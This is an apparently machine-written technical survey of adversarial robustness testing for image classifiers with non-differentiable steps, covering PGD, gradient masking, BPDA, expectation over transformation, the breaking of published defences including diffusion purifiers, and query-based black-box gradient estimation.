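# Testing the adversarial robustness of non-differentiable components, and the limits of gradient-based pre-screening

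## What a gradient test measures, and what a non-differentiable component does to it

Adversarial robustness is the degree to which a machine-learning system keeps giving the right output when somebody alters its input to make it fail. Researchers mostly measure it by attacking the system. They take inputs that it handles correctly, search for small changes that make it err, and count how often the search succeeds. For neural networks, the search usually follows the gradient, a list of derivatives that show how fast the system's error changes as each number in the input changes.

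Many systems contain steps for which the gradient is zero or does not exist. Examples include image compression, decision trees, cut-off scores, splitting text into units, and calls to another program. An attack that follows the gradient can fail on such a system for reasons unrelated to its robustness, leading the tester to overestimate how robust it is.

### Adversarial examples, budgets and robust accuracy

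The term "adversarial example" comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They looked for the smallest change to a correctly classified image that would make the network assign it a label they had chosen. They could not solve that problem exactly, so they used an approximate optimisation method. The changes they found were too small to see, but they made AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, label a series of unrelated pictures "ostrich". The definition has hardly changed since. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) describes an adversarial example as a natural-looking input, made by a small and well-crafted change to a real one, on which the network gives the wrong output.

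Random changes do far less harm than adversarial changes of the same size. On images of handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues drove one small network to zero accuracy with changes averaging 0.058 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. Random noise of size 0.1, nearly twice as large, caused that network no errors. They described adversarial examples as low-probability "pockets" that sampling around an input rarely hits. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) illustrate the general difficulty with a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials would have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure. Attacks are therefore preferred to random testing because they search for failures deliberately.

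An adversarial test has to limit how far an attacker can change an input, because otherwise the attacker could replace it with a different one. This limit is the perturbation budget, ε. An altered input x′ counts only if D(x, x′) ≤ ε, where D measures its distance from the original x. The most common measure for images is the ℓ∞ norm, under which no pixel may change by more than ε. A usual setting is 8/255, or eight of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. A budget of ε = 0.5 is meaningless because an attacker can then turn every image the same flat grey, and no classifier can do better than guessing. In other fields, the size of the change is the wrong thing to limit. Carlini and colleagues point out, for example, that altered malware has to remain malicious, and the number of bytes changed may not matter.

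Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that the system still classifies correctly after the attack. The quantity that people would like to know is slightly different:

- true robust accuracy: the share of inputs for which the output is right for *every* x′ within the budget;
- measured robust accuracy: the share for which the output is right for the *one* x′ that the attack returned.

For systems whose answers don't involve randomness, the measured robustness is an upper bound on the true robustness, because an input that survives every allowed change also survives the changes the attack tries. A better attack may lower this bound. Running several attacks and counting an input as lost if any of them succeeds also tightens it. A lower bound requires a mathematical proof, and Carlini and colleagues note that the available proof methods often work only on networks designed for them.

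Attacks also differ in what information they use. A white-box attack uses the system's internals, usually its gradients. A black-box attack uses only the system's outputs for inputs the attacker chooses. It is score-based if those outputs are numbers such as class probabilities, and decision-based if the attacker sees only the final label. Carlini and colleagues recommend white-box testing even for systems whose internals are secret, following the principle from cryptography that a defence should not depend on keeping its workings secret. They add that robustness to white-box attackers implies robustness to black-box ones, but not the reverse. That implication assumes the strongest possible white-box attacker. The white-box attack a tester actually runs may be much weaker, and often is when the system has a non-differentiable component.

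### Projected gradient descent

The standard white-box attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, established as the reference method. It raises the loss, the number that training pushes down and that grows as the output gets worse. (The word "descent" survives because raising the loss is the same as descending its negative.) From a starting point inside the budget, usually a random one, the attack repeats a single update:

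xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign( ∇ₓL(xₜ, y) ) )

Here y is the correct label, L is the loss, and ∇ₓL is its gradient with respect to the input. The sign function reduces each pixel's derivative to +1 if brightening the pixel raises the loss, −1 if darkening it does, and 0 if the derivative is zero. The attack moves each pixel by the step size α in that direction. The projection Π then brings the result back inside the budget, which for the ℓ∞ norm means clipping each pixel to between x − ε and x + ε. A single step with α = ε and no random start is the older fast gradient sign method.

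Mądry and colleagues ran projected gradient descent (PGD) from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The end points were far apart, but their losses clustered tightly, without outliers. From this they conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would find inputs with much higher loss than PGD does, so a network robust to PGD would be robust to all such attacks. They conceded that isolated points of much higher loss might still exist.

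The evidence is good for neural networks whose gradients carried information about where the loss was high. The conjecture concerns attackers who use gradients, and neither it nor the evidence covers a system whose gradient is zero.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) noted in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that in all testing of this kind, an attacker needs to demonstrate only one way past a defence, while a defender has to show that no attack can succeed. A successful attack produces an altered input that anyone can check by running the system, whatever method was used to find it. A failed attack provides no comparable proof, because there may be no adversarial example within the budget, or the attack may have taken too few steps, used steps of the wrong size, or followed a gradient that didn't lead to one.

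Gradient masking occurs when adversarial examples exist but the system's gradients do not help to find them. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes image classifiers on which PGD with 50 steps and five restarts lowered accuracy by only a few percent, while an attack that replaced part of the gradient calculation with an approximation succeeded nearly 100% of the time. Those classifiers were fully differentiable, so masking does not require a non-differentiable component, but such a component makes it much more likely, and sometimes certain. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) explains that a model is safe when the allowed region contains no adversarial example, and that breaking the gradient does not guarantee this.

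### Components without a usable derivative

Software computes a system's gradient by the chain rule, multiplying the derivatives of its successive steps. If an input passes through a preprocessing step g and then a classifier f, the derivative of the whole is the derivative of f times the derivative of g. A single step with derivative zero therefore makes the whole gradient zero, however informative the classifier's own gradient is. For testing purposes, a non-differentiable component is one whose output jumps or is discrete, so that its derivative is zero almost everywhere or does not exist.

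Taken literally, "non-differentiable component" would also cover the ReLU, a common neural-network function that returns its input if positive and zero otherwise. The ReLU has no derivative at zero, where its slope changes from 0 to 1. This is harmless in practice because an input seldom lands exactly on zero, and the slope is correct on either side. Where a convex function has no derivative, the machine-learning library PyTorch uses the smallest slope of any line that touches the curve there and stays under it, which for the ReLU is 0. This rule can give a wrong slope. For example, ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x and so has slope 1 everywhere, but applying the rule to each term gives slope 0 at x = 0. The error is confined to that point, so an attack that moves slightly away gets the right slope.

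The ReLU and a rounding function both lack a derivative only at isolated points, but rounding is flat between those points and jumps at them, so the derivative misses all of the change in its output. The ReLU never jumps, and where it is active its slope describes how the output will change. One defence deliberately exploited this difference by replacing the ReLU with "k-winners-take-all", which keeps the k largest values in a layer and sets the others to zero, so that the output jumps when two values change rank. According to SecML-Torch's *Defeating Noisy Gradients*, a tutorial for a robustness-testing library, an attack aimed at that mechanism later showed that the defence had hidden the adversarial examples without removing them.

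Components that do cause trouble reach that state by several routes, and the route affects what a tester can do about it.

**Rounding and compression.** Reducing an image's bit depth means storing each pixel with fewer possible values. Three bits per colour channel give eight levels, 1/7 apart. If pixel values are evenly spread, an attacker with a budget of 8/255 can push about 44% of them across a rounding boundary, and each of those jumps by 1/7, more than four times the budget. The rounded values of the rest cannot change. Rounding therefore blocks some changes and magnifies others, and its derivative is zero in both cases. JPEG compression converts blocks of pixels into frequencies and rounds the results, and the rounding breaks the gradient. Preprocessing does not always break it. Mucsányi and colleagues observe that cropping and rescaling an image are differentiable, and that an attacker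 can run the gradient through them.

Some components make hard decisions. A threshold turns a score into yes or no. A decision tree applies a series of thresholds, which divide the input space into boxes, and gives every input in a box the same output. A nearest-neighbour classifier outputs the most common label among the stored examples closest to an input, so its answer changes only when the set of closest examples does. Hand-written rules, such as "block the payment if the country is on this list", behave in the same way.

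**Discrete inputs.** Text is difficult for gradient tests because the input itself is discrete. Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a token can't be changed by a small amount such as 0.01. The model converts each token into a list of numbers, and derivatives can be taken with respect to those numbers, but a small step along them generally produces a list that matches no token. Carlini and colleagues single out language for this reason, in contrast to audio, which is mostly continuous, like images.

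Some systems apply a randomly chosen transformation to the input, or add noise, each time they run. For any fixed draw, the rest of the system may be differentiable, but the gradient from one draw can be a poor guide to the next, so Athalye and colleagues average gradients over many draws. If the input affects a discrete random choice, such as which of two models will handle it, differentiating each branch separately also misses the input's effect on that choice.

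A system may send its input to an outside program, such as a virus scanner, database or search engine, and use the result. Automatic differentiation stops at that call, even if the function the program computes is smooth, because it can only differentiate operations it has recorded, and the program's operations ran elsewhere.

### A rounding filter, worked through

For example, suppose a filter receives a number x between 0 and 1, rounds it up to the next tenth to get h(x) = ceil(10x)/10, and accepts the input if h(x) < 0.55. The input is x = 0.43 and the budget is ε = 0.08, so an attacker may choose any value from 0.35 to 0.51.

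| Value chosen | h(x) | Decision | Share of the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 to 0.40 | 0.4 | accept | 31.25% |
| above 0.40, to 0.50 | 0.5 | accept | 62.5% |
| above 0.50, to 0.51 | 0.6 | reject | 6.25% |

The filter is vulnerable at this budget because moving x from 0.43 to 0.51 flips the decision. PGD started at 0.43 misses this change. The attacker wants h to rise, so h can serve as the loss, but its derivative at 0.43 is zero. The sign of zero is zero, so every step has length zero and the attack is still at 0.43 after a thousand steps. Random starting points help only if one happens to fall above 0.50, which flips the decision before the first step. Any other starting point stays where it is.

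If the budget is reduced to 0.06, the largest value within reach is 0.49, which rounds up to 0.5, so the filter really is robust. PGD started at 0.43 still gets a zero derivative and returns the input unchanged. The attack's output therefore doesn't distinguish this true pass from the false one at the larger budget.

How the software treats the rounding step determines what the tester sees, which may be an error. In a PyTorch forum thread titled *RuntimeError*, a user had marked the output of a custom function as non-differentiable, and the backward pass, the stage that computes the gradient, failed. A reply in another thread, *Loss.backward() throws error because output tensor has no gradient*, explains that the gradient of a threshold would be zero everywhere except at the jump, where it would be undefined or infinite. An error is the safest outcome for testing because nobody can mistake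 it for a result.

The software may instead return zero. The first of PyTorch's rules is to use the true derivative wherever one exists, and for the filter at x = 0.43 it exists and is zero. No warning appears. The attack runs for its full number of steps and returns the original input, which then counts toward robust accuracy. This case is easy to overlook because the calculation is correct.

The software may instead return the derivative of a substitute. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, an open-source library of attacks and defences, lets each defence supply an estimated gradient, and by default the estimate assumes that the defence leaves its input unchanged. For the filter, this means using the real h on the forward pass and a slope of 1 on the backward pass, which is the idea behind backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). With steps of 0.02, the attack now moves from 0.43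 to 0.45, 0.47, 0.49 and 0.51, and the fourth step flips the decision.

The default slope of 1 works here because h(x) stays close to x. If the filter had used 1 − ceil(10x)/10, that slope would have had the wrong sign and sent the attack in the wrong direction. When an attack with a substitute derivative fails, the substitute may have been a poor choice, and the usual doubts about failed attacks also apply. A success is as conclusive as with any other attack, since the real filter made the final decision.

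Random sampling needs no derivative. A value drawn uniformly from within the budget has a 0.01/0.16, or 6.25%, chance of landing in the rejecting strip, and 72 independent draws have a 99% chance of landing there at least once. If brute-force sampling with 100,000 or more points finds adversarial examples that a gradient attack missed, Athalye and colleagues therefore treat this as a symptom of masked gradients.

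Random search does not scale, however. If there are ten such numbers, each at 0.43 with the same budget, and the filter rejects only if all ten round up to 0.6, the chance per draw falls to 0.0625¹⁰, about one in a trillion. The random search that Carlini and colleagues suggest as a sanity check, a few hundred thousand samples per input, would almost certainly find nothing. The attack with the substitute slope, using the sum of the ten rounded values as its loss, would still need four steps. An image has thousands of such numbers, so testers are reluctant to give up gradients even where they are unreliable.

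Gradients are also used because they are quick to compute, since a single backward pass yields every derivative at once. This speed matters most for a pre-screening gate, a quick test that runs before a full robustness evaluation to decide what gets tested further, and how. Gates usually use gradients for this reason. *Auto-ART* (Talluri, 2026) describes one such gate and reports that, on the largest network timed, the gradient signal took 3.1 seconds, against 5,420 seconds for AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks.

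## Defences built on non-differentiable steps, and how they were broken, 2017 to 2025

Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, coined the term "gradient masking" for defences that leave a model without useful gradients. Their example was replacing a neural network with a nearest-neighbour classifier. They argued that such a defence only hides the directions in which the model is sensitive, so the same attack can still succeed if the attacker finds those directions another way.

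They discovered them with a transfer attack, which builds adversarial examples on one model and tries them on another. They trained a second network to imitate the target's answers, used that network's gradient to build adversarial images, and gave the images to the target. In one test, the target was a digit classifier trained on adversarial examples with changes of up to 0.15. When the attacks could make changes of up to 0.3, a single-step attack using the target's own gradient succeeded on 10% of images, while images built on the imitation succeeded on 39%. The target's own gradient was therefore less useful for finding its weaknesses. When they trained the target on changes of up to 0.3 instead, both success rates fell to about 1%.

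### Why the defences looked sound

Several groups nevertheless built defences around steps with no usable derivative, for serious reasons. In *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017) tested five ways of transforming an image before classifying it. Three were simple: cropping and rescaling, reducing the image to three bits per colour channel, and JPEG compression. The other two rebuilt the image. Total variance minimisation keeps a random half of the pixels and constructs the simplest image that agrees with them. Image quilting replaces the picture with small patches from a store of one million, all cut from clean images.

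Some of the arguments for these defences did not depend on gradients. Adversarial changes are small and finely structured, and compression discards fine detail. Quilting goes further, producing an image that contains no pixels from the attacked one. These defences also make no assumption about how the attacker measures the size of a change, whereas training a network against one kind of attack does.

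The rest of the case was that these defences would make adversarial examples harder to find. Guo and colleagues wrote that the transformation should ideally be complex, non-differentiable and perhaps random, so that even an attacker who knew both the transformation and the classifier would struggle to attack them together. This was reasonable in 2017, when the strongest known attacks all used gradients.

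Their first tests assumed an attacker who knew the network but not the defence, so the adversarial images were built against the undefended network and then transformed. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the network classified 76% of clean images correctly and failed on nearly all attacked ones. Averaging its predictions over 30 random crops raised accuracy on attacked images to between 40% and 60%, and quilting or total variance minimisation raised it to between 30% and 40%. These results supported the claim that the transformations removed adversarial changes, but gave little evidence that an informed attacker could not search for images that would defeat the defence.

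Buckman and colleagues had a different theory, that neural networks respond too linearly to their inputs, so many tiny changes add up. Their thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of ones followed by zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. The code stays the same if the pixel rises to 0.69, but one digit flips if it rises to 0.71. PGD cannot take small steps through such codes, so Buckman and colleagues designed an attack that searched the codes directly, and they trained their network against it. Athalye and colleagues write that the defence's reported accuracy was 80% at ε = 0.031 (about 8/255) on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Ordinary adversarial training, which trains a network on PGD examples, reached 47%.

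### Going round a shattered gradient

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven of them relied on what the three researchers called obfuscated gradients, meaning gradient masking that follows necessarily from a defence's design. They distinguished three kinds:

- **Shattered gradients** do not exist or are wrong, because of a non-differentiable step or numerical instability.
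- **Stochastic gradients** change from run to run, because the defence makes random choices.
- **Vanishing or exploding gradients** arise when a defence repeats a computation many times, feeding each output into the next round. The chain rule then multiplies so many derivatives that the product shrinks to almost nothing or grows too large to use.

The list is not exhaustive. *Guidance Through Surrogate* (2022) describes masking caused by label smoothing, which trains a network to be slightly less than certain of every answer. Label smoothing involves no broken operation, randomness or long chain.

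For shattered gradients they devised BPDA. Suppose a preprocessing step g stands in front of a classifier f, and x̂ is the attacker's current image. In the simplest version, each round of the attack goes as follows:

1. Run the real system forwards, computing g(x̂) and then f(g(x̂)).
2. Compute the gradient of f in the ordinary way, at the point g(x̂).
3. Where the chain rule calls for the derivative of g, use 1, as if g had returned its input unchanged.
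4. Move x̂ along the resulting gradient, bring it back inside the budget, and repeat.

In symbols, the gradient of f(g(x)) at x̂ is approximated by the gradient of f at g(x̂).

The substitute slope is justified because preprocessing has to leave an image recognisable, so g(x) ≈ x. A function that stays close to its input must rise about as fast as its input over any reasonable distance, even if it is flat at almost every point. The rounding filter has an average slope of 1 although its derivative is 0, which is why the substitute slope moved x from 0.43 to 0.51.

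The general version does not need g(x) ≈ x. The non-differentiable step can sit anywhere in the network, and the attacker needs only a smooth function that resembles it. For thermometer encoding, Athalye and colleagues replaced each digit with the amount by which the pixel exceeds that digit's threshold, or zero if it falls short. At 0.66 the first six digits then have slope 1 and the last four have slope 0. (Their formula recovers the real digits by rounding down, which would make every digit zero; rounding up gives the encoding they describe.)

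The substitute belongs only on the backward pass because the attacker is trying to fool the real system. If a tester used the smooth substitute in both directions on the rounding filter, an input of x = 0.51 would give 0.51, which is below the threshold of 0.55, and the tester would record a failed attack even though the real filter rejects that input. If a neural network follows the step, the search direction also becomes less accurate, because the attacker computes the network's gradient at an image the network never receives. When Athalye and colleagues replaced the step in both directions, the attack failed completely against one defence and was many times less effective against thermometer encoding. Even with the substitute used only on the backward pass, BPDA often needs more iterations than an ordinary gradient attack because each one follows an approximate gradient.

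The 2018 study used BPDA to reduce a thermometer-encoded network's accuracy to 0%, from 50% under its designers' own attack. The version that Buckman and colleagues had also trained against their attack fell from 80% to 30%, well below the 47% of ordinary adversarial training. Training against a weak attack had evidently made the network resistant to little besides that attack. The original evaluation contained a hint of this, because adversarial examples transferred from another model left only 67% accuracy, compared with 80% under the white-box attack. The 2018 study lists a transfer attack that beats a white-box one among the warning signs of masking.

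Athalye and colleagues broke bit-depth reduction and JPEG compression with the identity substitute. Quilting and total variance minimisation are random as well as non-differentiable, so for these they combined the substitute with averaging over draws. The strongest of the five transformations had kept accuracy above 60%, and they reduced it to 0% at the smallest budget that Guo and colleagues had considered.

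This result is also evidence against the argument that compression protects a model by removing small changes. An attacker who runs the real compression at every step can keep only the changes that survive it, and enough survive for the attack to work, even though compression removes many changes made without regard to it. Guo and colleagues told the attackers privately that quilting may hold up better against someone who lacks full information about the quilting process, but that protection would last only as long as the details stayed secret.

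### Randomness and long chains

Averaging gradients over many draws, the remedy for randomised defences, goes by the name of expectation over transformation (EOT). If t is a transformation drawn at random, the attacker maximises the average loss over all draws, and uses the fact that the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

∇ E[ f(t(x)) ] = E[ ∇ f(t(x)) ]

Stochastic activation pruning randomly switches off parts of the network. Athalye and colleagues found that averaging the gradient over ten random draws at each attack step was enough to break it. The defence's original evaluation had used a single step along the gradient from one draw.

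Xie and colleagues defended a classifier by randomly resizing and padding each image. They considered an attack over many random patterns but dismissed it as computationally impossible. The strongest attack they tested used a small fixed set of patterns and reduced accuracy to 32.8%. Later attackers averaged over newly drawn random patterns and reduced accuracy to 0%, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong in all ten trials.

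For long chains, attackers use a different method, reparameterisation. The attacker writes the image as x = h(z), choosing h so that the defence g leaves the image unchanged, i.e. g(h(z)) = h(z). The attacker then searches over z using the gradient of f(h(z)), without differentiating through g.

Defense-GAN uses a generator, a network that turns a short list of numbers z into an image of a handwritten digit. The defence replaces each input with the nearest image it can find among the generator's outputs, using many steps of gradient descent to search. Athalye and colleagues searched directly for a z whose image was close to the original and misclassified, and they always found one. A perfect search by the defence would have returned these images unchanged, but the actual search is imperfect and altered them, which made the attack fail. They then used BPDA to reduce accuracy to 55%, making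 Defense-GAN the only one of the seven defences that they broke only partially.

| Defence | Source of the obfuscation | Images | Budget | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | shattered | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (ℓ∞) | 0% |
| Image transformations | shattered, partly random | ImageNet | 0.005 (ℓ2) | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | shattered | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (ℓ∞) | 5% |
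| Stochastic activation pruning | stochastic | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (ℓ∞) | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | stochastic | ImageNet | 0.031 (ℓ∞) | 0% |
| PixelDefend | vanishing or exploding | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (ℓ∞) | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | vanishing or exploding | handwritten digits | 0.005 (ℓ2) | 55% |
| Adversarial training | none found | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (ℓ∞) | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | none found | CIFAR-10 | 0.015 (ℓ∞) | 15% |

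In the table, ℓ2 means the root-mean-square change per pixel. The data sets and budgets differ, so the rows can't be used to rank the defences. Thermometer encoding, the image transformations and PixelDefend also had versions with adversarial training, which the table leaves out.

Two entries need a qualification. Local intrinsic dimensionality is a statistic computed from an input's distances to its nearest neighbours. Its proposers used it to help detect adversarial examples and did not offer it as a defence. It has a gradient, but the gradient is misleading because the set of nearest neighbours changes as the input moves. The attackers ignored the detector and built examples that the classifier got wrong with high confidence, and the detector failed to flag 97% of them. PixelDefend uses an image-generating network to move each input towards more probable images. Its designers thought an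 end-to-end attack impractical because of vanishing gradients and the computation required. BPDA treated the whole procedure as the identity and reduced accuracy from the claimed 46% to 9%.

### Transformations built to be far from their input

The identity substitute depends on g(x) ≈ x, so some defenders tried to violate that condition. In *One Man's Trash is Another Man's Treasure*, Xiao and Zheng (2019) transformed each image before classification by running an adversarial attack on it. The attack searches for a version of the image that fools a separate, simpler network, changing each pixel by up to 0.2, more than six times the usual limit for an attacker. The search starts from a random point and repeatedly takes steps that use the sign function, whose derivative is zero.

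Xiao and Zheng attacked this defence themselves with BPDA, putting smooth substitutes inside every step. The attack worked when the transformation took one or two steps, but beyond four it hardly ever found an adversarial example. They attributed this to approximation errors that accumulate from step to step. A toy calculation shows how quickly errors can accumulate. Suppose each step's substitute has the wrong sign one time in ten, independently. The product of the signs is then right 90% of the time after one step, 66% after five and 55% after ten, when guessing would be right 50% of the time.

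That result is weak evidence of robustness. The defence began to appear robust at about the point where the estimate of its gradient was no longer useful, and gradient masking would produce the same result. Training the classifier on such heavily altered images may also have made it more robust, as the defence's designers argue, but a failed BPDA attack cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

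In *Mitigating Advanced Adversarial Attacks with More Advanced Gradient Obfuscation Techniques*, Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2020) proposed that a preprocessing step should be non-differentiable, leave the classifier's answers unchanged, and produce an output that differs substantially from the input and varies each time. They met these conditions by following a compression method with either random resizing and padding or a random displacement of pixels. In their tests, 10,000 rounds of BPDA with averaging succeeded less than 7% of the time. These attacks were targeted, so they succeeded only if the system gave one particular wrong label, which is harder than causing any error.

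Their reasoning holds against BPDA with the identity as the substitute, which is how they describe the method, but BPDA in general allows any substitute. Moving pixels changes an image a great deal when compared position by position, yet for a fixed draw each output pixel is a copy of some input pixel, so its derivative is known exactly. An attacker could therefore differentiate through the displacement, use the identity only for the compression, and average over draws. The 7% figure comes from the designers' own tests. Settling the matter would take an attack designed specifically for this defence, which Qiu and colleagues hoped others would develop. There is much clearer evidence of how transformations far from their input fare under prolonged attack in the case of diffusion purification, where independent groups have retested the same defences for years.

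### Diffusion purification

Diffusion models generate images by removing noise in many small steps. A purifier uses a diffusion model to clean an input that may be adversarial. It adds enough random noise to hide a small change but not the subject of the picture, then removes the noise step by step and passes the result to the classifier. DiffPure, the best-known purifier, takes 100 denoising steps on a CIFAR-10 image.

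Each of those steps is differentiable, but computing the gradient through all of them takes too much memory, because ordinary software stores the intermediate results of every step. *ADBM* (2024) found the existing tests of DiffPure insufficient and also describes this memory constraint. Testers therefore approximated the gradient, much as they would for a non-differentiable component. DiffPure's designers used the adjoint method, which estimates the gradient by solving a second equation backwards, and others used BPDA. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) questioned whether the attacks in common use, many of them tailored to adversarial training, were the strongest ones against purifiers. Lee and Kim's own attack computed gradients through a shortened purifier with fewer, larger steps.

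Checkpointing computes the exact gradient by storing only the image after each step and recomputing the rest during the backward pass, which requires one extra forward run. Several groups adopted it, but Kassis, Hengartner and Yu inspected their implementations in *DiffBreak* (2024, published at NeurIPS 2025) and concluded that the gradients were wrong.

One fault came from rounding, which made the times used in the recomputation differ very slightly from those of the original run. Over DiffPure's 100 steps, the discrepancy grew until the error was as large as the gradient. Another fault affected guided purifiers such as GDMP, which steer the denoising towards the original input. The gradient code ignored the input's influence on that steering. A third was in the code for the DiffHammer attack, which combined gradients for large steps with images from small ones. Earlier tests had also averaged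 the gradient over only 10 to 20 random draws, although it kept getting steadier up to about 64.

The other problem was that most testers purified the finished adversarial image only once before checking the label. Wang, Fu and colleagues had already pointed out in *DiffHammer* (2024) that this ignores an attacker who submits the same image again. If an image fools the system on 10% of purifications, the system classifies it correctly in a single check 90% of the time, but in all ten of ten checks only 35% of the time. Kassis and colleagues corrected the gradients and counted the defence as failing on an image if any of ten purifications at any stage of the attack led to an error. All the figures below are for CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255.

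| Purifier | How an image is scored | Earlier robust accuracy | With corrected gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | one draw | 70.64% (adjoint), 62.11% (checkpointing) | 48.05% |
| GDMP | one draw | 75.59% (BPDA), 24.53% (shortened purifier) | 19.53% |
| DiffPure | worst of ten draws | 36.91% | 17.19% |
| GDMP | worst of ten draws | 31.05% | 7.03% |
| MimicDiffusion | one draw before, worst of 128 after | 92.67% | 2.73% |

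The ten-draw rows use a larger classifier than the others, and their earlier figures come from PGD where the later ones come from AutoAttack.

For DiffPure, counting repeated draws mattered more than using exact gradients. With one draw, exact gradients did no better than the best earlier methods, since Lee and Kim's shortened purifier had already reduced robust accuracy to 48.28%, though Kassis and colleagues used 10 attack steps where earlier work used up to 100. On the larger classifier, with corrected gradients throughout, DiffPure's robust accuracy fell from 35.16% with one draw to 17.19% with ten. GDMP had only 8.59% left with one draw, so nearly all its apparent robustness came from bad gradients.

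MimicDiffusion, the extreme case, generates a new image from pure noise and uses the input only for guidance. The guidance is itself a gradient, so an attacker needs a second derivative. Standard software omits this without raising an error unless the user requests it. The original test therefore used gradients that carried almost no information about the input, and the reported robust accuracy was over 92%.

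Counting the worst of ten draws is probably fair for a spam filter, because a sender can retry indefinitely. A system that locks people out after a few failures gives an attacker fewer chances. Kassis and colleagues also tested a purifier that takes a majority vote over ten draws, and accuracy under attack was 39.45% for DiffPure and 16.8% for GDMP. With 128 draws, the figures rose to 47.72% and 32.81%. So randomness, used properly, does give some protection against this kind of attack. Each test used only 256 images and had no error bars, but sampling error alone is about three percentage points, which is too little to explain drops of 20 points or more.

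Kassis and colleagues defeated the majority vote with a different kind of attack. It spreads smooth changes over neighbouring pixels, and added noise dilutes these changes less easily. No purifier they tested kept more than 3.13% accuracy. The attack limits perceived difference rather than the change per pixel, so these results are not directly comparable with those in the table. *TARO* (2026) reports 0.0% accuracy for a DiffPure variant under the same attack and much better results for its own purifier, which was again tested by its designers.

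Researchers still disagree about why purification worked as well as it did. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) attributes the effect to randomness, which keeps the attacker from settling on an effective direction, and finds that purification does little to remove the adversarial change itself. Wang and colleagues argue that averaging gradients over all draws misleads the attacker, who does better to concentrate on the vulnerable ones. Kassis and colleagues reply that an accurate gradient steers the denoising network itself towards wrong outputs, so no special selection is needed. Their own results are mixed. With corrected gradients and scoring by the worst of ten draws, DiffPure's robust accuracy was 10.16% under the selective attack and 17.19% under the ordinary one. They call differences in that range noise, but this one amounts to 18 images out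 of 256. Under majority voting, the selective attack had no clear advantage on DiffPure and did worse on GDMP.

Comparing BPDA with exact gradients is the most direct test of BPDA's main assumption. Under majority voting, DiffPure's robust accuracy was 72.27% against BPDA and 39.45% against exact gradients, while GDMP's was 53.52% and 16.8%. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) attributes the gap to how much each purifier changes clean images. The identity is a good substitute for blurring and JPEG compression, which change clean images little, but a poor one for diffusion purifiers, which change them considerably.

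*Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) still tests a purifier for recorded speech with BPDA and averaging, because differentiating through the full process is computationally demanding. On DiffPure, the same approximation overstated robust accuracy by 33 percentage points.

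## Attacks that need only the system's outputs, 2017 to 2026

BPDA needs a smooth substitute for each non-differentiable step, and a poor substitute makes a system look more robust than it is, as happened with DiffPure. A black-box attack instead uses the system's outputs to choose the next inputs, without differentiating any part of it. Someone attacking a system over the internet often has to work this way, and a tester who owns the system can do the same when its gradients may be unreliable. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) point out in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that a white-box gradient attack is not always the most suitable, even with full access, because some losses are easier to optimise from outputs alone.

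Without a backward pass, an attack has to gather the information that pass would provide a few numbers at a time, so it needs many queries, meaning runs of the system on a chosen input. An attack's query budget is the maximum number of queries it may make.

### Estimating a slope from scores

The simplest method measures one derivative at a time. ZOO (zeroth-order optimisation), which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2017, raises and lowers a single input number xᵢ by a small amount δ and compares the losses:

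gᵢ = [ L(x + δeᵢ) − L(x − δeᵢ) ] / 2δ

Here eᵢ is the direction that changes only the i-th number. The attack needs scores because it computes the loss from the class probabilities that the system returns. Estimating the whole gradient takes two queries for every number in the input. *GenAttack* (Alzantot, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) gives a figure of 536,406 queries per step for Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier that takes images of 299 × 299 pixels in three colours. ZOO therefore estimates only some of the derivatives at each step, and needs many more steps.

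Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, changed all the numbers at once. Their attack uses natural evolution strategies (NES). It draws a random direction u, with each entry taken from a standard normal distribution, and queries the system at x + σu and x − σu. If the loss is higher at x + σu, the estimate moves towards u, and otherwise away from it. The average over m directions is:

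g = (1/2mσ) Σ [ L(x + σuⱼ) − L(x − σuⱼ) ] uⱼ

PGD then uses g in place of the gradient. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) built a similar attack from SPSA (simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation), an older optimisation method. SPSA's directions contain only +1s and −1s, so every pixel changes by the same amount, up or down.

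### Why the estimate works on a function that jumps

Neither formula contains a derivative, but it is not obvious that they should give a useful direction when the system has none. The reason is that they estimate the gradient of a different function, a smoothed version of the original. Let f be the quantity the attacker measures, and average it over random noise around x:

f_σ(x) = E[ f(x + σu) ]

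The average can also be written as an integral over the noisy points y = x + σu, where p is the bell-shaped density of the noise:

f_σ(x) = ∫ f(y) p(y − x) dy

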